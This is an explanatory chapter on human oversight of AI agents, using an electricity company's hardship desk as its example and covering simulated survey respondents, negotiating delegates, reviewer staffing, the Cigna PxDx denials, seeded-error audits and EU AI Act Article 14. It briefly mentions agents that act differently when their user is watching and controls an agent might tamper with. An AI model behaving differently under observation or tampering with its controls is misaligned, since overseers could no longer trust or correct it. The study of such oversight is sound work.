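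The company can use written requirements to decide which tests it needs, and written assumptions to cover choices that no test can settle. Several participants who used the specification display praised its list of assumptions, and two used the list to find errors. An employee might accept the hardship agent's arithmetic but reject its assumption that April's lower pay was temporary. However, the evidence that such lists help reviewers catch more errors is weak. The specification did best in the second Microsoft study, but participants took over two minutes longer per answer with it than with the other displays. In the third study, participants worked faster and were more confident but did not catch more errors.

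The list would probably be better if the company wrote the requirements before the agent started, and software marked each one as met only when a test or a record in the billing system confirmed it. A requirement supported only by the agent's own claim would stay unticked, with a link to the document the employee needs to read.

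## Agents that stand in for people

In the cases so far, an agent does an organisation's work and a person checks it. An agent can also stand in for a person. If the electricity company wants to know what customers think of a new rule for payment plans, it could ask simulated customers instead of real ones. A customer could send an agent to negotiate with the hardship desk. In both cases, the agent's output represents the views or wishes of someone who may never see it.

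### Simulating people

*Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) introduced that name for programs that simulate believable human behaviour. The researchers put 25 of them in a small virtual town resembling the computer game The Sims, where they woke up, cooked breakfast and went to work. Each agent kept a written record of its experiences, and a language model condensed these memories into more general conclusions, called reflections. The software retrieved relevant memories and reflections, which the model used to plan what the agent did next.

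The evaluation tested whether this behaviour was believable, which is easier to achieve than accurately predicting what a particular person would do. The paper warned against using such agents in place of real human input.

Some of the same researchers then simulated real people. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The researchers gave a language model each transcript and told it to imitate the person interviewed. The participants and their simulations then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Two weeks later, the participants answered the same questions again.

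The study's best-known result, an accuracy of 85 per cent, is the simulations' match rate divided by the participants' own consistency. The simulations matched participants' answers 69 per cent of the time, so about three in ten simulated answers were wrong. Participants matched their own earlier answers 81 per cent of the time. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 71 per cent on the same scale, so the interviews added 14 points.

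Park and colleagues later repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5. Simulations of 200 participants, based on each person's interview and other survey answers, predicted their answers correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for simulations based on demographics alone. When asked again, the participants repeated their own answers 80 per cent of the time. But in games with real money, no simulation predicted people's choices better than assuming that everyone made the average choice.

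The simulations also exaggerated the results of five psychology experiments, typically by a factor of 4.9 even with all the data. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who planned an experiment from such a simulation might recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required. Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, after collecting the data.

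### Tests on new questions

A simulation of a specific person is often called a digital twin. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people and their twins, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and luxury goods, and compared the two groups on 164 outcomes.

The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is perfect. Twins given only demographic information scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The 500 answers therefore added almost nothing to accuracy, though they helped somewhat in telling people apart. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged 0.20 with the full profile and 0.15 with demographics alone.

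That correlation compares different people's answers to the same question. The 2024 study correlated each person's answers across questions, which is an easier test. If nearly everyone supports one policy and opposes another, a simulation can score well by giving everybody the popular answers, without showing which customers disagree.

The two studies may also differ because Park and colleagues' questions were closer to the data behind their simulations. They removed the question they were asking from that data but often left in others from the same survey, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects. A company with records of how customers pay their bills might therefore simulate customers' views on instalments fairly well but their views on nuclear power badly.

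### Groups and their differences

Many errors about individuals don't cancel out, so they still matter to a pollster. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, studied four models with 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities. They found that models misportray groups and flatten them by leaving out differences between their members. They added that a prompt such as "answer as a Black woman" can essentialise an identity, treating it as if it determined what a person thinks.

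In Park and colleagues' later figures, answers simulated from demographics varied only 70 per cent as much as real ones, and their correlation with political ideology was 0.57, compared with 0.26 for real people. Adding the interviews and survey answers closed a little over half of each gap.

Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) that their synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, especially for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

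*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its simulations got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 per cent of the time. However, a statistical model that used only demographics was right 76.8 per cent of the time, and a simulation can get the direction right and still exaggerate the difference.

Flattening is a particular problem when a company consults people to find out what it has overlooked. A simulated low-income customer will probably have the problems typical of low-income customers. If the rule's writers forgot about customers who support relatives in another household, the simulation may well omit those customers too.

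### How many people a simulation is worth

In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) express a simulation's accuracy as a number of people. A simulation is worth *r* respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of *r* people. They asked 16 models to estimate what share of a population would choose each answer.

On 961 questions from older surveys, the models' answers were as informative as those of 6 to 23 respondents. A random sample of 23 people would typically miss the true figure by about 10 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. On 250 questions from polls taken after the models' training, the range rose to 7 to 49, partly because most of these polls came from the United States and Western Europe, whose people models simulate better.

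Using several models hardly helped because their errors were related. On the older surveys, the 16 models together were only as informative as 25 respondents, when they would have been as informative as 207 if their errors had been unrelated. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93 per cent of the time, so a company can't check one simulation by running another.

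Real answers from the same survey were much more useful, as the results for Claude Fable 5.2 on American weekly polls show:

| What the estimate used | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 31 |
| The model and 12 others | 33 |
| The model, shown real results for three other questions | 39 |
| The model, shown real results for half the survey | 51 |

The improvement was larger for subgroups such as young voters. For these, the model alone was as useful as polling 27 members of the group, and when it had the real result for the whole population, it was as useful as polling 163. It is therefore much better to ask people a question directly and use the model to break the answer down by group than to ask the model everything.

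These averages hide large errors on some questions. A tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error, and nothing in the output showed which ones. Models may also have memorised published surveys. Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on the General Social Survey but no more than 79 on any of the other six survey programmes.

An election can test a simulation against a result that it can't have memorised. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic data had a typical error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties in 14 races, compared with 6.4 points for polling averages. Verasight sells real surveys, so it has an interest in this result, and 14 races is a small sample.

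### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

Prediction-powered inference is a method for combining many simulated answers with a smaller number of real ones. Researchers simulate an answer for each of *N* people whose characteristics they know. They also put the question to *n* real people and simulate those same people's answers. Then

estimate = average of the *N* simulated answers + average of (human answer − simulated answer) among the *n* people.

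Suppose the electricity company wants to know what share of its customers would prefer smaller instalments over a longer period. It simulates 10,000 customers from their account records, and the simulated share is 60 per cent. It also asks 500 randomly chosen customers, and the share is 9 percentage points lower in their real answers than in their simulated ones. The corrected estimate is 60 − 9 = 51 per cent.

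*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) explains why this works even if the simulation is biased. If the simulation's estimate is 9 points too high among all customers, it will also be about 9 points too high among the 500, and the second term removes the error. This correction requires both groups to represent the same population. If only satisfied customers answer the survey, the method will correct the simulation towards their views.

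Whether the simulation makes the estimate more precise depends on how much the gap between human and simulated answers varies from person to person. When the two groups are independent samples, the variance of the estimate, which measures its random error, is approximately

(variance of simulated answers)/*N* + (variance of the gap)/*n*.

When 500 people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, their answers have a variance of 0.25, and an estimate from those answers alone has a variance of 0.25/500 = 0.0005. If 10,000 simulated answers have a variance of 0.20, and the gap between a person's real and simulated answers has a variance of 0.09, the combined estimate has a variance of 0.20/10,000 + 0.09/500 = 0.0002. Matching that precision without the simulation would take 0.25/0.0002 = 1,250 human answers, so the simulation saves 750 interviews.

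If the gap has a variance of 0.30, the result is 0.00002 + 0.0006 = 0.00062. That is as precise as 403 human answers, so the company would have done better to ignore the simulation and use its 500 human answers alone.

With these numbers, a gap variance of 0.09 means that human and simulated answers have a correlation of about 0.80, and a variance of 0.30 means a correlation of about 0.34. Peng and colleagues' twins averaged a correlation of 0.20, so the plain method would do even worse with them. Researchers can avoid the loss by shrinking the simulated answers towards their average before using them, so that a weak simulation counts for less. The 500 answers are then worth about 500/(1 − *R*²), where *R* is the correlation. That is about 560 for a correlation of 0.34 and about 520 for 0.20.

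Wei and Zhu found gains of this size when they tested the method on 83 questions from two American surveys, using census data to supply the larger group. Statistical models trained on survey answers made the estimates as precise as those from a survey 7 to 12 per cent larger, and language models helped less. The jump from 500 to 1,250 would need a much better simulation than these models provided.

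The correction also applies only to the quantity being estimated. If the simulation is 10 points too high for tenants and 10 points too low for homeowners, and the company has equal numbers of each, the errors cancel out and the overall estimate is right. But the simulated figure for tenants would still be 10 points too high unless the company corrected it with tenants' own answers. Wei and Zhu found smaller gains for estimates of how answers vary with people's characteristics than for simple averages.

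*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of human answers between questions before anyone has answered. The variance formula suggests a general rule of asking more people where the gap is likely to vary most. Bang and colleagues compared two simpler plans with the same budget. Asking 50 people every question and adding the simulation was equivalent to having 81 respondents per question, while asking 100 people half the questions and simulating the rest was equivalent to having 72.

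Simulating customers doesn't give the real ones a say. As eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* points out, a policy's legitimacy often comes from hearing the people it affects most, and predicting their views accurately is not the same as hearing them. A company could reasonably use simulated customers to find confusing questions in a draft survey, but it shouldn't announce that customers support a rule when it has asked none of them.

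### Agents that bargain for people

A delegate is an agent that acts for a particular person in dealings with others. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared delegates with two weaker kinds of help. In the experiment, 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three. Each player had chips of several colours and a private value for each colour. Players took turns proposing a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two decided whether to accept.

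Participants played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model. As an advisor, the model recommended a move. As a coach, it commented on the player's move, and as a delegate, it moved for the player. Players decided on each turn whether to use the help.

More players favoured the advisor (44 per cent) than the delegate (19 per cent), but only access to the delegate significantly increased the group's total gains. In all three games, the model's proposals created more joint value than people's own proposals, but players with an advisor or coach often changed or ignored them. In the terms used for the hardship desk, their wrong-override rate was high. Players without help also gained 21.6 per cent more when others used delegates, because they received better offers.

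This is good evidence that people can lose value by overruling an agent that is better at a task. It is weaker evidence that delegates beat advisors, because a significant result and an insignificant one may not differ significantly from each other. The experiment also removed the hardest part of delegation, which is finding out what the person wants. The experimenters had assigned every chip a value, so the model had each player's exact preferences. A customer who sends an agent to the hardship desk may not have decided whether a lower instalment matters more than clearing the debt before winter.

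*Choose Your Agent* measured gains for whole groups, but a company that delegates its purchasing cares mainly about its own. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examines whether agents bargaining between firms in supply chains advance the interests of the firm they represent. It compares their deals with a theoretical equilibrium, in which each side plays as well as it can given what it knows. The paper points out that agents let firms bargain with suppliers too small to be worth a person's time, and that mistakes then spread across all those contracts. If an agent overpaid 2,000 suppliers by $50 each, no single contract would look wrong, but the firm would lose $100,000.

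People who use the same kind of agent can still get different deals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues (2025) in which results varied substantially depending on who had delegated. Someone who can write clear instructions may get a better price than someone who can't.

An agent could also negotiate differently when its user is present, which is the subject of *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026). If it does, watching it negotiate a few times is a poor test of what it will agree to without supervision.

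### What the person has to decide

Suppose a customer can afford at most $80 a month, and the company's hardship desk would accept $55 or more. The customer's agent negotiates with the company's agent. Any instalment between $55 and $80 is better for both sides than no agreement.

The customer has to set the mandate, meaning what the agent should try to achieve, because an agent that infers it from the customer's past might get it wrong. Peng and colleagues list negotiation among the proposed uses of digital twins, but their twins reflected individual differences only weakly and were too rational. Park and colleagues found that even interviews did not fix this excess rationality in games about money. A delegate built the same way might hold out for the last $5 when its owner would have settled to stay on good terms with a landlord or supplier.

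Limits state what the agent may not do, whatever it is offered. The customer could forbid any instalment above $80 and any mention of a relative's illness. The agent must also keep the $80 limit secret, because the company's agent is less likely to accept $60 if it has that figure. For a shopping agent, a payment card with a $200 limit is safer than an instruction to spend no more than $200.

Limits prevent a disastrous deal but not a poor one. Monthly instalments of $57 and $78 are both within the customer's limit, but the customer can't easily tell that $78 is a poor result without knowing that the company would have accepted $55. A published table of typical plans would help more than another look at the agent's reasoning.

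The other side should know that it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent represents, and whether the agent can make a binding promise. For example, an employee who reads "I have no savings" needs to know whether a customer wrote it or a model filled it in. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) notes that people in experimental games tend to treat AI players less generously, which may tempt owners to hide the agent. It also notes that people may respond better when they understand that a human benefits from the agent's earnings, which is a reason to name the person the agent represents rather than conceal the agent.

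Ratification is the person's acceptance of the finished deal. Zhu and colleagues suggest a veto window, in which the delegate's deal takes effect unless the person objects in time. This suits a small purchase that the buyer can return, but it works less well for a year-long payment plan, because a customer who misses the message while in hospital would be bound by the plan. Like other consequential actions, such a plan should require the customer's explicit approval.

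The right to refuse also affects the other side. A customer could reject one agreed plan after another in the hope of a lower instalment, and the company could do the same to get a higher one if its own agent's offers needed an employee's signature. Both agents should therefore state at the start who still has to approve the deal and by when.

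## How an organisation makes review work

A person approving a negotiated deal or a payment plan needs time to read it, access to the evidence and permission to refuse. Employees at the hardship desk can't give themselves these things, so the quality of their review depends largely on decisions the company makes before they see a plan.

### The task and its oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide these arrangements into two layers. The task layer is the work itself, which at the electricity company includes the agent, the customers' requests, the staff who use the plans and the rules they follow. The oversight layer consists of the people, tools and procedures that monitor this work and intervene to reduce harm. They define oversight as deliberate, so the company has to assign people to it and train them.

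They argue that the oversight layer often needs at least three parts. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, systemic oversight looks for patterns and changes the system, and compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. The electricity company could divide them like this:

| Oversight | Who does it | What they look at | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hardship-desk employees | One plan and the customer's file | Change, refuse or pause the plan |
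| Systemic | An engineer and the desk's manager | Errors and corrections over days or weeks | Change the agent's instructions, the tests or the staffing |
| Compliance | An officer outside the desk | Complaints, samples and the company's legal duties | Order a change or suspend the agent |

An employee who adds a missing discount helps one customer, but someone who sees the same correction 20 times in a day can fix the discount list for every later customer. This works only if the corrections reach that person, so the three groups need a routine way to report to each other.

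Gaube and colleagues' three aims for oversight are, from least to most demanding, handover, error detection and synergy. This order makes sense for the judgement each aim requires, but taking over from a failed agent can need far more staff than checking a working one.

### How many reviewers

If reviewers spend five minutes on each of 1,000 requests a day, the work takes 83 hours. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on cases, and the rest on breaks, calls and reports, can decide 72 requests. The desk therefore needs 14 reviewers each day. If holidays, illness and training keep people away 15 per cent of the time, it has to employ 17.

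A quick way to test any review policy is to divide the reviewers' total time by the number of decisions they must make. If a manager cuts the team from 14 to seven and still expects 1,000 decisions a day, the time for each decision falls from five minutes to two and a half, even if the written policy still requires a full review.

Reviewing only the 200 doubtful requests takes 17 hours of work a day, which requires three reviewers. But if the agent breaks down one morning, those three can decide only 216 of the day's 1,000 requests, and the other 784 customers have to wait. The company would need other trained staff to call on, or a safe default such as suspending all disconnections until the agent works again.

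In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists only 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants still tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about learning where the AI was weak, concentrating on borderline cases, or choosing tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

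The first two approaches would suit the hardship desk, while the third would leave the hardest files unread. The workshops were small and looked at how people experienced the task, so they are poor evidence of which approach finds the most errors.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported a much more extreme case. According to internal documents, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

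Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") is more than ten years old. Its software compared each insurance claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each diagnosis, and marked mismatches for denial. According to former employees, Cigna's medical directors, the doctors who rule on claims, then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

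The 300,000 denials take 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but at five minutes each they would take 25,000 hours, or about 100 reviewers working on nothing else for the two months. Some Cigna doctors ruled on more than 10,000 cases in a month. ProPublica also cites court testimony that one medical director at another insurer, Aetna, could rule on 10,000 cases a year, which allows about eight minutes per case over 220 six-hour days.

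Cigna's savings seem to have depended on the speed of its reviews. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had paid many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that this would add 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, so reviews that cost more than that would have cancelled the savings.

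Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5 per cent to do so. At that rate, judging PxDx by successful appeals would have shown an error rate of at most 5 per cent, however many denials were wrong. One patient appealed the denial of a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test had just found one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

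Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was incorrect that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews never deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. In a July 2023 statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payment for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures, and in a fact sheet it accused the story of "gross mischaracterizations". ProPublica didn't establish how many claims PxDx approved, so the 1.2-second figure applies only to denials. But Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

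State insurance commissioners and federal lawmakers raised concerns after the report, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. Patients sued in July 2023, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Under the patients' insurance plans, a medical director was to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its process met this term because doctors used the system to issue the denials, but the court held that the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

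The court was ruling on whether the patients had a case, so it had to assume that most of their allegations were true. It did not find that Cigna's doctors had behaved as the patients described. It dismissed every claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the patients' claims broke federal benefits law.

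No court has yet decided who is right. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, and a second class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut. The California court has set a trial for 30 November 2027.

PxDx matches codes against a list and doesn't need a language model. An agent could write a different, well-argued reason for each denial, which would make the same kind of review look much more careful.

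### Controls and how they fail

The first control against nominal review is to name the people responsible and give them the power to stop the agent, so that nobody assumes somebody else is watching. Putting someone on a rota does not guarantee any of the four conditions for an effective overseer that Faas and colleagues adopt from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own conduct (which fatigue can remove), and the motivation to do the job well.

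The power to stop can also be too blunt to use. If an employee who suspects a fault in one discount can only shut down the whole desk, they will probably wait until they are sure. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report by more than 100 AI experts, describes controls that slow an agent, pause it or cut off particular resources before anyone shuts it down completely. It also recommends keeping these controls where the agent can't tamper with them. The hardship desk could have a button that pauses only the plans involving that discount.

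A second control is separation of duties. The engineer who writes the agent's instructions and sets its threshold for asking shouldn't also approve changes to them. Suppose the desk falls behind, and the engineer lowers the threshold from 96 to 90 per cent. The backlog disappears because fewer cases reach the employees, so the change looks like an improvement until customers start to miss payments. A second person who must approve the change can ask how it will affect the number of wrong plans.

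A check by a second person fails if that person doesn't understand the setting and takes the engineer's word for it, or if both answer to a manager who cares only about the backlog. Gaube and colleagues' framework doesn't require two people, because it describes roles and one person can hold several. A company could complete the template with the same person configuring the agent and checking it.

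Second reviews are most useful for the plans that an employee has changed. The employee in the earlier example changes 39 plans a day, repairing 20 and spoiling 19 that were right. A colleague could decide all 39 again from the files for $195. Restoring ten of the 19 spoiled plans would save $5,000, provided the colleague didn't undo any of the repairs. Rereading the 961 plans that the employee approved would cost much more, and only 30 of them are wrong.

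Two reviewers may each rely on the other. Gaube and colleagues also found this risk when they applied their template to hiring with two official overseers. The colleague at the hardship desk could see the file and both versions of the plan without being told which one the agent wrote.

Logs let the company reconstruct a decision when a customer disputes it. For each plan, the log should record the agent's version, what the screen showed, which documents the employee opened, what they changed and the terms that took effect. The company needs the records of the screen, the documents and the changes to prove that the employee did more than click.

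The Cigna case shows two ways records can work against careful review. Cigna gave its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared, and reviewers can easily come to treat such a count as a speed target. The company's records also determined who could challenge the process. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that three of the six patients had no such letters on file. Those three had no evidence to the contrary, so the court ruled that they could not sue over the use of PxDx. Outsiders can rarely check a company's logs, which is a reason for the company to tell each customer how it reached its decision.

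Random sampling covers the plans that nobody would otherwise review. Suppose an employee checks 40 of the 800 routine requests each day, at a cost of $200. If a faulty update makes 10 per cent of routine plans wrong, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9<sup>40</sup>, or 98.5 per cent. If a fault affects a single customer, the chance that the sample includes that customer's plan is only 5 per cent. Sampling therefore reveals common faults quickly but does little to protect individuals. It also fails if the employee checks the agent's summary instead of the original documents, or if the desk drops the sample whenever it gets busy.

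Incident reports pass what one employee learns to the people who can fix the cause. If missing discounts account for 20 of the day's 50 errors, a report that leads to a better discount list could save up to $10,000 a day. Employees will stop writing reports if nothing changes as a result, or if each report counts as a mistake on their record. The company should also ask for reports of near misses, such as a wrong plan that an employee caught in time, because they show where the agent is weak before a customer is harmed.

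Finally, the company has to protect people who refuse to approve a case they haven't had time to read. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her...*, Rucker and Armstrong report that Debby Day said Cigna threatened to fire her for working too slowly. "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers," Day said. Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee and said it expects thorough and objective reviews, according to a ProPublica newsletter by Shepherd.

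The dispute shows why a written right to refuse may not be enough. An employee can have that right and still lose a bonus for missing a daily target, which gives them another personal reason to click "approve". A company could leave refused cases out of the target and send them to someone outside the desk. If refusals rise, the company should first check whether the reviewers have enough time.

### Measuring the catch rate

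None of these controls measures how many errors the company's reviewers miss. The company can measure this by adding seeded errors, which are plans it has deliberately made wrong, to the review queue. The software must remove these plans after review so that none reaches a customer.

The number of seeded errors depends on the precision the company wants. For a catch rate *c* and a margin of error *d*, the usual formula for 95 per cent confidence is

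*n* = 1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*d*².

If *c* is near 50 per cent and the company wants to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.25/0.01, or about 96. To estimate it to within five points, *n* must be 384.

With 20 seeded errors a day, a team reviewing all 1,000 plans would see 96 seeded errors in a week. A single reviewer who handles 72 cases a day would see only one or two a day and would need about three months to reach 96. Even then, two equally good reviewers could easily differ by 10 points by chance, so the results are a poor basis for ranking individuals.

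Using real errors would be much more expensive. With 5 per cent of plans wrong, an auditor would have to check about 1,920 reviewed files to find 96 errors, which would cost $9,600. But seeded errors overstate the catch rate if they are easier to find than real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 70 per cent of wrong instalments and 10 per cent of missing discounts. If the agent makes both errors equally often, and no others, the true catch rate is 40 per cent, but a test with only wrong instalments would give 70 per cent. The company should model its seeded errors on those that customers and auditors have found, and estimate the catch rate for each kind separately.

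Seeded errors might also keep reviewers alert. Airports use a similar method, called threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screener about them. One reason to do this is that people miss things more often when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. Wolfe and colleagues later found the same tendency in newly trained airport screeners.

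In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tested several ways to stop people missing rare targets. Most failed. The one that worked gave people short periods of practice with common targets and feedback on each answer. Afterwards they were better at finding rare targets, even without feedback. This supports short practice sessions with many seeded errors more directly than it supports scattering a few through the day. The tasks were also quite unlike checking a payment plan, because a volunteer looking for a tool knows what one looks like, while an employee may not think to look for the missing discount.

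In the same experiments, people missed rare targets mainly because they had become less willing to report them, rather than because they had become worse at telling targets from harmless objects. A remedy that makes people more willing to report targets will therefore also produce more false alarms. If seeded errors raised the hardship desk's catch rate from 40 to 50 per cent but also raised its wrong-override rate from 2 to 3 per cent, employees would repair five more plans a day and spoil nine or ten more. The company therefore needs to measure both rates, and it could find the wrong-override rate by reviewing every changed plan a second time.

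### Who takes the blame

Even if everyone at the hardship desk does what the company expects and catches 40 per cent of the errors, thirty wrong plans will still go out every day, each approved by an employee. When one of those plans harms a family, the log will show which employee approved it and when.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light went off when the system signalled a valve to close. The operators concluded that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open and cooling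 water was escaping. They received much of the blame, although the designers had given them a light that didn't show the valve's position.

The hardship agent's "Checked discounts" could mislead an employee in much the same way. Gaube and colleagues' conditions for successful oversight are a reasonable way to decide who is responsible. The reviewer must have the right information, be able to notice and interpret it, have the authority and skill to act, and have a workable way to intervene. If the discount list wasn't on the screen, or the day's target allowed 20 seconds per plan, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the screen or set the target. If the April payslip was in the file and the employee had five minutes but didn't open it, the employee deserves some of the blame.

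To apply this test later, the company needs to record the conditions of the review as well as the employee's click. The log could include how many cases the employee had that day and whether any documents failed to load.

Cigna's medical directors fit Elish's description only in part. Their signatures appeared on denials that came from a list and a batch process they may have had no part in designing. ProPublica published several of their names, but the California patients sued the company rather than the doctors. The directors were also doctors whose job was to use medical judgement, so they had a stronger duty to object than a clerk would. Day and Cigna disagree about how freely they could object.

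### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers need to be able to do the work themselves so that they can recognise errors and take over when the agent fails. Gaube and colleagues warn that using AI can weaken this ability, because people practise less and get less feedback on their own decisions.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that introduced an AI tool to point out possible growths. They compared examinations done without AI, both in the three months before the tool arrived and in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

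That is a fall of about a fifth within months, in doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the tool arrived, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it, so the doctors weren't saving it for harder patients. But the study was observational, and nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the tool over the whole period. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the clinics may have become busier. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it can't separate these explanations from a loss of skill.

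Even if the tool caused the fall, the doctors may still know how to find adenomas. They may have got used to waiting for the software to point at something, and so looked less actively on the days without it. That habit might disappear if people regularly worked without the tool and saw their results, but they would need practice and teaching if they had lost the skill.

At the hardship desk, the risk that employees lose their skill probably grows as review becomes lighter. An employee who used to work out 72 payment plans a day and now approves the agent's may, after a year, struggle to say what a household can afford. New employees are in a worse position because they may never have worked out a plan. In practice, the desk could then no longer take over from the agent. The rate *h* at which employees get a case right, which determines when the agent should ask, would also fall.

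The company can use its daily sample to maintain employees' skill by having them work out those 40 plans from the files before they see the agent's version. The $200 then pays for practice as well as an audit. Split among 14 people, the sample gives each only about three plans a day, and nobody has shown how much practice is enough. The company can at least track how often each employee's own plan is right, and schedule more unaided work if that share starts to fall.

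## What the law requires of human oversight

Giving reviewers time to read a file, access to the evidence and protection if they refuse to sign costs money, and a company under pressure may leave these measures out. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, will require some of them for systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

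### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 covers the system's design, which is the provider's job. The first of the five paragraphs in the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can oversee a high-risk system "effectively" while it is in use. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including when the system is misused in reasonably foreseeable ways. Oversight is meant especially for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy.

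The third paragraph requires oversight measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The paragraph does not require a person to approve each action, so a human-on-the-loop arrangement could comply if the risks are low enough.

The fourth paragraph lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do:

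| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Example at the hardship desk |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the agent tends to miss discounts, and notice if it starts to miss more |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Know that people tend to approve plausible plans |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "Checked discounts" means one list or both |
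| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Change $90 to $60, or work out the plan without the agent |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halt the agent without leaving a customer between an old plan and a new one |

The provider must "enable" these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". The article does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could supply every control in the table to a team that misses almost all errors.

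Point (b) is unusual because it puts a finding from psychology into law. It is also the weakest of the five, since it requires only awareness. Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail, and the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, yet bad advice misled both groups. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how hard this duty will be to enforce. A regulator can check that the manual warns about automation bias, but can hardly establish whether an employee had the bias in mind when approving a particular plan.

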